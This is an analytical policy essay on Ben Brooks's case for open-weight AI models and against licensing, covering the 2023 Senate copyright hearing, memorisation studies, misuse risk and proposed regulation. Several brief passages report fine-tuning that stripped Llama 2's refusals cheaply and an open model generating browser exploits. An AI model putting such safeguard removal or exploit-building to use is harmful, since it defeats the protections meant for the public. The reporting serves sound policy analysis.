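# Ben Brooks's policy case for open AI models and against frontier-AI regulation

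## Ben Brooks, open models and the 2023 Senate copyright hearing

Ben Brooks is a technology policy specialist who argues that capable AI models should be openly available by default. He opposes licensing, which would require government approval before anyone could develop or release a model; compute thresholds, which attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP); and broad liability for developers over what others do with their models. Brooks contends that these measures would stop open release in practice, even though none bans it by name. His argument is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, but an early statement of it came at a United States Senate hearing on copyright in July 2023, where he spoke for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

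### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Brooks calls a model open if anyone can download its weights. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host.

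A company that runs its own model can monitor what users ask of it, refuse requests and suspend accounts, but it has no such control over copies that people run themselves after it publishes the model. Brooks's written testimony to the Senate, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, listed filters that block unsafe prompts and images. These worked on Stability AI's own applications and programming interface, and someone running Stable Diffusion at home could use it without them. A developer also cannot recall a published model. Stability AI has since retired the versions at issue in its English litigation with the picture agency Getty Images, but copies on other people's machines still run.

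The developer also loses control of changes, because others can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to alter its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Brooks acknowledged to the senators that the developer of an open model may have no financial or contractual relationship with the people who customise it, or with its deployers, who build it into products.

His definition is looser than that of the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer supply the code, the weights and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Stable Diffusion would not have met the first requirement,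 since its licence, OpenRAIL, prohibits a range of unlawful or unethical uses. Brooks called it open because the company published the code and parameters and others could adapt them. The looser usage suited both his employer's product and his policy argument, which depends on who can obtain and alter the weights, whatever the licence.

### Career and interests

Before he worked on AI, Brooks handled policy on ridesharing at Uber, digital assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and drone delivery at Google's Wing, according to OpenUK's short profile, *Ben Brooks*. All three businesses depended heavily on what regulators would permit. He then led public policy at Stability AI and later became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. He now leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, which develops image models.

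Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability AI researchers, also publishes open models. One of the founders, Robin Rombach, co-wrote the research behind Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 the company released two versions of its FLUX.1 model for download, one of them for non-commercial use only, and kept the strongest version for paying customers.

Both AI employers therefore had a financial interest in the rules that Brooks discussed. Stability AI adapted its models for partner organisations and offered computing services for running them, and by the time of the hearing it was defending copyright suits on both sides of the Atlantic. His testimony and his 2023 and 2024 submissions for Stability AI state the company's position. The essays he published as a fellow give his own views, though he wrote them between two jobs in the same industry.

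In March 2023 Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. Brooks did not ask for a pause in his testimony four months later, but his position did not flatly contradict the letter, because he presented Stability AI as a maker of practical tools and disclaimed any "quest for an alien superintelligence".

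### Open models at a copyright hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee's intellectual property subcommittee met on 12 July 2023, with Christopher Coons as chair and Thom Tillis as ranking member. Brooks testified alongside Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who had worked on *Doctor Strange* and *Black Panther*; Dana Rao, general counsel of Adobe; Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group; and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University.

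The first substantive section of Brooks's written testimony was about open models, which he credited with transparency, competition and grassroots innovation. He did not discuss fair use until page eight. He also promoted open models when answering the 22 questions that Tillis sent afterwards. Asked which foreign policies the United States should copy or avoid, Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, put "foster innovation in open models" first, urged Congress to support them "as a public resource", and mentioned his company's push for amendments to the EU's draft AI Act. Asked about lost creative jobs, he replied that open models would spread the gains beyond Silicon Valley. When Tillis asked whether companies might start scraping private files from cloud storage, Brooks recommended that organisations customise open models in house.

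Openness did matter directly to copyright in one way. Coons asked whether owners knew that Stability AI had used their works, and Brooks replied that they could look. Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, a public list of five billion image links and captions compiled by a nonprofit, and a website let anyone search it. That is a real advantage over a developer that keeps its data secret, but it comes from the open dataset. A company can publish a model's weights without disclosing its training data. In his August answers, Brooks accepted that developers may choose to keep their datasets closed.

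### Fair use, consent and pay

Fair use is a US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it transforms the original; the nature of the work; how much the user took; and the effect on the work's market. Brooks argued that training is fair use because models learn facts, ideas and structures that copyright does not protect, much as a student does in a library or gallery, and because training leaves people free to enjoy the originals. He doubted that the technology would be possible otherwise.

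Tillis asked Brooks which of the four fair-use factors would still favour him if training were not transformative under *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a May 2023 Supreme Court decision. Brooks declined to answer, citing litigation, and for the same reason would not say who should be liable when a system infringes.

Sag made the legal argument more fully. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), he described training as usually a "non-expressive use", like the copying that courts have allowed for search engines, reverse engineering and plagiarism detection. He added that this depends on the model's outputs. A properly trained model with adequate safeguards would not produce images or text that resemble its inputs too closely, he said, and a developer that neglected good practice might lose the defence.

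Ortiz objected to the use of her work in training, whether or not a model's output resembled it. She had found almost all of her work in the training data. Nobody had asked, credited or paid her, and the resulting systems now competed with artists for the same jobs. Users had also typed artists' names into image generators to get work in their style. They had done this with the name of the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski about 400,000 times by December 2022, according to Ortiz (2023), in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*. She did not oppose generative AI as such, but she asked Congress for laws requiring consent, credit, compensation and transparency.

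Coons asked Brooks twice about payment, and Brooks replied by talking about the size of the dataset. When Mazie Hirono asked again, Brooks acknowledged that "there is no arrangement in place" for the initial training on billions of images. Tillis later pointed out that Stability AI's chief executive had publicly suggested that its models would one day be fully licensed. Brooks responded by citing opt-outs, watermarks and unspecified new incentives for creators.

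The claim that such models need unlicensed work looks weak for images. Adobe had already trained its Firefly generator on its stock library, openly licensed material and works out of copyright, and Rao told the subcommittee that extra image science had made up for the smaller dataset. Getty launched a generator trained on its own licensed library the same year. Ortiz objected that Adobe had never given its stock contributors a chance to opt in, so by her standard a licence does not always mean consent. The claim is harder to dismiss for language models, which need trillions of words.

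American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, in suits against Anthropic and Meta. One of them, Vince Chhabria, warned that the defence could fail if plaintiffs proved harm from a flood of competing machine-made works. His warning is close to Ortiz's point and conflicts with Sag's advice to the senators that commercial replacement is not the test. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed it was not a generative AI case. Ortiz's own class action against Stability AI and other image companies is also unresolved, and the judge has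 moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

### The 160 million opt-outs

Brooks offered an opt-out rather than prior consent. He said Stability AI had received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and would honour them when it trained new versions of Stable Diffusion. The compilers of LAION-5B had also respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers what they may collect.

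Coons restated the arrangement more plainly, saying that artists who take the initiative to search the dataset may find their work there and can then ask for its removal. Harleston remarked that it is hard to opt out if you don't know what has been opted in. Ortiz asked what happens to people who have never heard of robots.txt. Artists who post on somebody else's site also don't control that file. Ortiz wanted developers to start with public-domain works and license anything else.

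Alex Padilla asked how a system unlearns a picture after the artist objects. Brooks replied that Stability AI retrained some models from scratch on a new dataset, while others were fine-tuned variations that might keep the same basic knowledge. An opt-out therefore takes full effect only when the company next trains a model from scratch. With open models, retraining also doesn't change the weights that people have already downloaded, so the promise to honour 160 million requests applied only to future models.

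Coons also asked whether Congress should require an opt-out. Rao was open to requiring that a "do not train" tag stay attached to each work. Brooks cited European law, which requires opt-outs to be machine-readable, but didn't say whether he wanted an American equivalent. When Coons asked how an opt-in rule would affect Stability AI's business, Brooks talked about the improper use of people's likenesses.

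### Whether models store their training images

Brooks told the senators in writing that "the model does not store the material in this training data," which is the easiest of his claims to check. It must be right for the typical image, because the weights of the first Stable Diffusion fill a file of about four gigabytes, or roughly two bytes for each of some two billion training images. Brooks also showed a generated hand with nine fingers as evidence that the model does not fetch hands from a database. The picture is decent evidence that the model does not assemble collages, but it cannot show that no training image survives in the weights. Brooks conceded this two pages later, when he described "overfitting" as a training defect through which a determined user might obtain a "lookalike work".

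Ortiz cited a measurement of the defect from *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022). Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion captions from its own training data and estimated that 1.88% of the resulting images closely reproduced a training image. They compared the results with only a small part of the dataset, so they will have missed some copies. But ordinary users do not type in training captions, so I would put little weight on an extrapolation Ortiz quoted of 23.5 million near-copies from a single portrait app.

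In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues looked for the worst cases of memorisation. They took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and recovered 109 near-copies. On this evidence, memorisation is rare and mainly affects images that recur many times in the data. That supports Brooks's proposed remedy of removing duplicates, and it refutes the claim that the model stores nothing. Stability AI knew of the problem. When it announced a music model in September 2022, it warned that diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, are "prone to memorization and overfitting". Ortiz put this passage before the subcommittee.

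An English court later used words close to Brooks's own. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, a case over Stability AI's use of Getty's photographs, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) wrote on 4 November 2025 that "the model itself does not store training data". She therefore held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British copyright law. The ruling supports Brooks less than this wording suggests, because Getty did not allege that the model contained copies of its pictures. It argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed its rights. Getty had also dropped its claim over training, for lack of evidence that any took place in the United Kingdom, and its claim over outputs, after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. Smith did find some trade mark infringement, in generated images that carried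 Getty's watermarks.

The copyright point remains open. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the point a novel question on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Smith also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. The appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

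A German court has ruled the opposite way. In a suit by the music collecting society GEMA against Suno, a song generator, the Munich regional court held in 2026 that memorisation inside a model is itself reproduction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court likened memorisation to the lossy compression of a JPEG or MP3 file. It also considered American fair use and rejected the defence, partly because Suno had got round YouTube's download restrictions.

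The appeal's outcome matters more for open models than for closed ones. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Smith found that offering Stable Diffusion's weights for download in Britain, where people did download them, amounted to importing the model. If the Court of Appeal decides that the weights are an infringing copy after all, publishing them could itself make a developer liable.

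## Why Brooks wants powerful models released, and the risk of misuse

Most of the argument over open models is about danger, not copyright. In May 2025 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier interviewed Brooks for the Lawfare podcast episode *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (2025). Brooks sorted the people in the debate into three camps. Some think nobody should build models whose abilities they can't predict, let alone release them. Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen want to build and release the models. The middle camp consists of companies and researchers who want to build powerful models but are very cautious about letting anyone download the weights. Brooks argues mainly against this middle camp, because it treats limits on access as the main, and perhaps only, protection against catastrophe.

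### The case for keeping weights closed

The case for caution starts from the fact that a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. When nobody knows what a new model can do, a company that holds its weights back can still decide later whether to publish them.

Brooks accepts the facts behind this argument. He told Frazier that open weights make it more likely that people will misuse a model where its developer can't see them, modify it and expose abilities that the released version did not show, or discover a dangerous ability by accident after millions of downloads. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, he also accepted that closed weights and filters "measurably lower risk across several categories" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

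In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas defending against one takes years even when governments hurry. If so, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. Amodei was answering an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the trigger was Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to American frontier performance.

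Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest here too. But Amodei rejected a ban on open models and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Brooks's position is closer to Amodei's than his rhetoric suggests. In his AI Frontiers essay, he supports requiring frontier developers, "if necessary", to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. They differ on the burden of proof. Brooks would permit release unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Amodei wants tests to establish whether open release adds risk, with no presumption either way.

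### What people do with open weights

Brooks made his fullest case for the benefits while he worked for Stability AI. In March 2024 the company answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy. Stability AI (2024), in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, named Brooks as its contact and made four main claims:

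- **Inspection:** researchers and authorities can examine a model before and after a business builds a product on it.
- **Adaptation:** developers can fine-tune a model for their own language or trade. Training a new one with 70 billion parameters would have cost them nearly $5 million in rented computing.
- **Privacy:** a hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and send no confidential data to a supplier.
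- **Competition:** small firms can build products without depending on a few large companies for prices and access.

The case for privacy is the strongest of these, because a user who runs a model offline doesn't have to trust anyone's promise about data. The case for inspection is weaker. Having the weights allows tests that a closed service would not permit, but Stability AI conceded in the same document that the rules a model learns are "complex and opaque". Brooks also warned Frazier that Chinese open models might carry embedded vulnerabilities, some of them hard to see, and that warning would be much weaker if inspection reliably found them.

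To show how widely people build on open models, the company counted 78,493 variants on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The count is approximate, because it supposedly covers eighteen model families, but the ten in the company's table already add up to 79,735. More importantly, 44,395 of the variants derive from BERT, a small Google model that mostly classifies and analyses text and was not a concern in the licensing debate. BERT's variants also account for about nine in ten of the downloads listed. The figures show that outsiders build a lot on openly released models, but they provide little evidence about the effects of releasing a frontier model.

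In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Brooks reported over 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, both of which generate text. The 2024 table had listed 12,132 for Llama. This growth is substantial, even though the totals overstate the number of distinct useful tools because many derivatives are merges or compressed copies of other people's work.

### Digital feudalism and the gap between open and closed models

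The same essay warned of "digital feudalism". Brooks noted that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than the company's closed ones, and that Meta was hinting it might not openly release its best future models. He argued that if open models always lag behind closed ones, everyone who needs frontier capabilities will have to rent them from a few firms, on terms they can't inspect or change. Workers and small businesses would "rent their digital plows". On the podcast, he called the policy of releasing only small or outdated models the "poor cousin theory" of open source.

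The argument depends on ordinary businesses needing frontier ability, but Brooks told Frazier that 99% of deployers won't necessarily need the most advanced model. They need one that does useful work cheaply and that they can modify and run privately. A model a few months old may well be enough for that. If so, a short delay before open release would do them little harm, though a permanent gap of several years would do more.

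The gap between open and closed models has become short. Stability AI estimated that an open model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, but that Llama 2 rivalled GPT-3.5 after about eight. It told NTIA to expect open equivalents of closed models to follow quickly. That forecast was right. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

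Open models also seem to be widely used. They account for about a third of the world's AI work and about 4% of the money, according to *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026). Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the July letter, and the figures come from Mozilla's own report. If these figures are roughly right, most users do not yet depend on a few closed laboratories. Brooks could fairly reply that this is because open models have not been restricted.

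In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. Brooks later wrote in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill, that the agency had "refused to endorse restrictions". That is accurate, but it omits that NTIA left open the option of restrictions later.

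### Would restrictions hand the field to China?

The January 2025 Hill article made a strategic case for openness. Brooks, then a Harvard fellow, wrote it with Michelle Fang of Cerebras, a company that sells AI computing. They argued that Washington should worry less about China matching the best American laboratories than about the rest of the world building on Chinese open models, which by law must follow Communist Party doctrine. They warned that American licensing or export controls would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill". They recommended public investment in open models and a preference for them in sensitive government purchasing.

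Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones on some tests. In February, Brooks said that anyone can run R1 without DeepSeek's involvement and modify it to "unwind censorship". He advised the United States to "commit to ensuring that powerful models remain openly available" (both quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

Brooks was right that the competition would come from China. By late 2026, the leading open models were Chinese. But the United States had not restricted open release, so regulation can't explain why American open models lagged. American companies kept their best models closed largely by choice. This supports Brooks and Fang's case for public investment better than their case against restrictions, since avoiding new laws doesn't give a company a reason to publish an expensive model.

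The dependence they feared is also milder with open weights than with a service. DeepSeek can't switch off a copy that somebody has already downloaded, and users can retrain it, as Brooks said of R1. They depend on China only for the next version.

Beijing may not keep supplying open models on the same terms. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Semafor reported that the talks also covered open models and that curbs could raise costs for American businesses that rely on cheap Chinese AI. Ten days after the first reports, Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) cautioned against reading this as a final decision, because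 Xi had asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. Most AI would remain free to export, and open-source releases would have simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not cover technology that is already public. According to an account linked to the state broadcaster, cited by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, they would cover a large model if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it, if it had over two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters by Krikorian's figure, would have exceeded the size limit.

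Under the draft, foreigners could still use a restricted model through a Chinese company's website or programming interface. The draft would therefore treat closed access more leniently than the export of weights, putting open developers at the disadvantage Brooks fears from American law. The practical effect so far looks small, since the same account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained permission for open release. Even so, the prediction that China will supply open models if America restricts them is less certain than it was in January 2025.

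A stronger version of Brooks's case doesn't depend on who wins the market. American restrictions do not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. If those companies publish similarly capable models, the United States gives up the benefits of its own open models and gains little safety. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He wrote for Anthropic that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, and that to be effective, safety testing would have to be global and include China.

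### Four layers of defence

Brooks argues that the model is only one of several places to stop misuse. Stability AI described four layers of defence in its NTIA comment. Developers remove unsafe material from training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and attach a licence that forbids misuse. Deployers filter prompts and outputs. The law punishes users who commit fraud, hacking or abuse. Platforms such as social networks detect harmful content and limit its spread. The company admitted that no single layer was a "silver bullet" but claimed that together they were an effective defence.

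Someone who downloads the weights can remove much of this protection. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, until it refused fewer than 1% of them on two tests. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Brooks himself writes that people can sometimes undo refusals "with trivial ease". A licence won't deter a criminal either, and an attacker who runs the model at home can leave out the second layer, the filters.

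The law still applies to users, but it is mostly enforced after the harm is done, and police find it harder to investigate when no company holds a record of what the user asked. It is also weak against people who are abroad or don't expect to survive. Platforms can still help against deepfakes and propaganda, which do harm only when others see them, but an attack on a company's server doesn't pass through a social network. Brooks later widened this last layer to include software vendors that fix flaws, banks that block payments, and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA. Fine-tuning a model does not remove these barriers.

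So the four layers are a reasonable defence against fakes and fraud, which were close to Stability AI's business, but a much weaker one against mass-casualty weapons. The company came close to saying this when it wrote, in a passage on definitions, that with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "a single instance of theft or misuse could pose an unacceptable risk". It concluded that regulators should then look at any poorly secured weights, including those of closed models. That is sensible, but lowering the number of successful attacks isn't enough if even one could be unacceptable.

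Krikorian objects that closed models are not much safer, because a developer can revoke access only for its own customers and the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". But some attackers have been customers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations, and that it had detected them and banned their accounts. Controlling access does stop some attackers, but only until they can download an equally good model. Open models lag closed ones by about four months, so attackers usually won't have to wait long.

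### How much harm open models add

Brooks asks regulators to judge open models by marginal risk, meaning the harm they make possible beyond what existing tools allow. If a search engine gives the same dangerous instructions, withholding the model achieves little. The NTIA comment found limited evidence of added risk from weapons of mass destruction. In August 2025 Brooks went further and wrote in AI Frontiers that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages".

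He relied there on the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The January 2025 edition, which he quoted, described AI's real-world effects on biological weapons and on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders as unclear. That edition was already becoming outdated when he used it. Anthropic had added extra biological safeguards to its newest model in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same in July, because neither could rule out that its model would help a novice cause biological harm.

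Bengio's panel took account of these decisions in its February 2026 edition. It also reported that criminals and state-linked groups were actively using AI in cyber operations, though it still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It recognised that open models benefit research and people with few resources, but listed the same drawbacks that Brooks concedes: nobody can recall the models, users can remove their safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to trace. The new edition still supports Brooks's view that the risk is uncertain, but not his view that it is "negligible".

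The best direct evidence on biology supports Brooks, though it has limits. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so the models gave no measurable advantage. This fits the argument in the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the hard constraints on biological weapons include practical skill, equipment, materials and the screening of DNA orders.

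But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from a slight handicap (0.74) to a large benefit (2.62). The trial also tested novices, not trained biologists, and used models from mid-2025. Given the gap that Epoch AI measured, anyone can now download more capable models.

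Filtering the training data is one part of the developer's layer that might survive fine-tuning, because a model can't be made to recall what it never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text about biological threats out of the data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, and the filtering did not reduce their ability in unrelated subjects. This is the most promising result for Brooks's side, since it offers a safeguard that a developer can publish along with the weights. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it.

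Filtering will probably do less to prevent hacking than to prevent someone from making a pathogen. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which the developer wants the model to keep, while making a pathogen requires specialised knowledge that most users never need.

Hacking is also where Brooks's claim of negligible advantage has held up worst. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model in this field. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A skilled person could do this before, but the model makes it cheap, and its developer can't refuse requests or close accounts once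 someone has downloaded it. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes faster, which is the kind of downstream defence Brooks recommends, but they now have to do so before anyone with the model and $1,000 can build an attack.

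## Licensing, compute thresholds and the EU AI Act's open-source exemption

In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, written for Stability AI in March 2024, Brooks distinguished two ways a law can end open release. The company called licensing, which requires developers to get permission first, a direct intervention. It used "indirect" for duties that apply equally to everyone but that only a company still in control of its model can carry out. A developer that has published its weights no longer controls who uses them, so such duties can end open release even if the law doesn't mention it.

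### Direct and indirect restriction

Several licensing proposals were circulating by then. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted to require licences for models as capable as GPT-4. India had told companies to get its explicit permission before offering AI models to users, though it soon amended the order. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, proposed a licence for any model that scored 70% or more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and a ban on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Stability AI counted about 250 open models that would have needed a licence under Gladstone's proposal.

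Brooks argues that the conditions for getting a licence would rule out open publication, even if an agency could in principle approve it, because the agency would want to know who will use and modify a model, and an open developer can't say. Some supporters of licensing intend this result. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted rules under which sufficiently capable models "can't be freely shared around the world".

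Indirect restrictions are harder to spot. A law might require the same testing and record-keeping from a large laboratory and from a student who shares a fine-tuned model. It might make developers liable for what other people do with their models. Or it might require developers to ensure that every generated image carries a watermark, even though the deployer decides whether to keep the watermarking code.

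The objection is stronger against duties that depend on continuing control, such as monitoring users or shutting a model down, than against duties a developer can finish before release, such as testing. Testing may be expensive for a student but not for Meta. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that they should still face requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. Brooks partly agrees, since by 2025 he accepted outside evaluations for frontier developers.

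### The legal case against licensing

Brooks's legal argument begins with the US Export Administration Regulations, which generally do not apply to unclassified technology and software that are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts that the Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it restricted exports of certain closed model weights but not published ones. Four months later, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. Stability AI also pointed out that American negotiators had narrowed an international control on "intrusion software" to avoid obstructing researchers who disclose security flaws.

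These precedents describe the usual American practice, but they don't bind Congress, and the Commerce Department can rewrite its own regulations. The exception makes most sense for information that is already public, because controlling it achieves little. But American law sometimes forbids publishing dangerous information for the first time. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, restricts nuclear weapon designs even when a private citizen works them out.

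The free-speech argument rests on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department refused him permission to share the source code or his paper about it. According to Lawfare, a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction on his paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. Stability AI quoted a later ruling by a Ninth Circuit panel, which compared the restrictions to requiring mathematicians to get a license before publishing equations. Stability AI did not mention that the Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling in 1999 to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the court never decided the question.

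Even the withdrawn ruling was narrow. The panel protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it left open the status of code that only machines can read. Weights look more like machine code, since nobody can read ideas from a list of billions of numbers. The panel also objected that the scheme lacked firm deadlines and prompt court review, but a better law could provide both. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime anyway. Bernstein's case is more useful for drafting such a regime than for predicting that courts would strike it down.

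### How much evidence a restriction needs

Brooks's better argument puts the burden of proof on regulators. Writing in AI Frontiers as a Harvard fellow, he said they should restrict a powerful open model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He also wanted them to weigh their confidence in their estimates, along with the probability and severity of the harm, so that a dire but speculative forecast would count for less. He accepted controls on tools built for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible purpose.

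Anderljung and colleagues argue for licensing by comparing AI with other dangerous industries. Fines and bans punish a company after it has broken the rules, whereas a licence lets a regulator check first, as regulators do for aircraft, power stations, medicines and banks. They discuss licences for wide deployment and possibly for development too, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use it internally without selling it. As precedents for controls on development, they cite the special certification that experimental aircraft need before testing and the requirement that American laboratories register with the government before handling certain dangerous pathogens.

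Stability AI summarised the paper by Anderljung and colleagues as likening model licensing to aircraft certification and banking licences, but left out its conditions. Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 could be too burdensome. They also warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, and that an agency without enough expertise may end up serving the industry it oversees. Both sides want evidence and would try milder measures first, but they disagree about how much evidence is enough.

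Brooks's standard is hard to defend for a release that nobody can reverse. A regulator that wrongly holds back a safe model for six months deprives the public of six months of benefits, but it can't correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. The first open model able to cause a catastrophe will be new, so confidence in any estimate of its risk will be low. Brooks's discount for low confidence would then favour releasing it, even though the catastrophe itself could be the first proof of the danger.

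His proposal for outside evaluations partly answers this objection, because tests can produce evidence before release. But under his plan the developer still decides whether to release the model. If the tests went badly, the government would have an early warning but might have no power to act on it before the model was released. Brooks's rule allows restriction once the evidence is good enough, so it seems compatible with a narrow power to block a model that fails its tests, as long as other models can be released without a permit.

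### Approval before release in 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model.

| Bill | Who tests the model | Rule on release |
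|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Model must meet federal safety standards; Commerce Secretary can block it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards; government can block dangerous models |

A Senate draft bill reported in September would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

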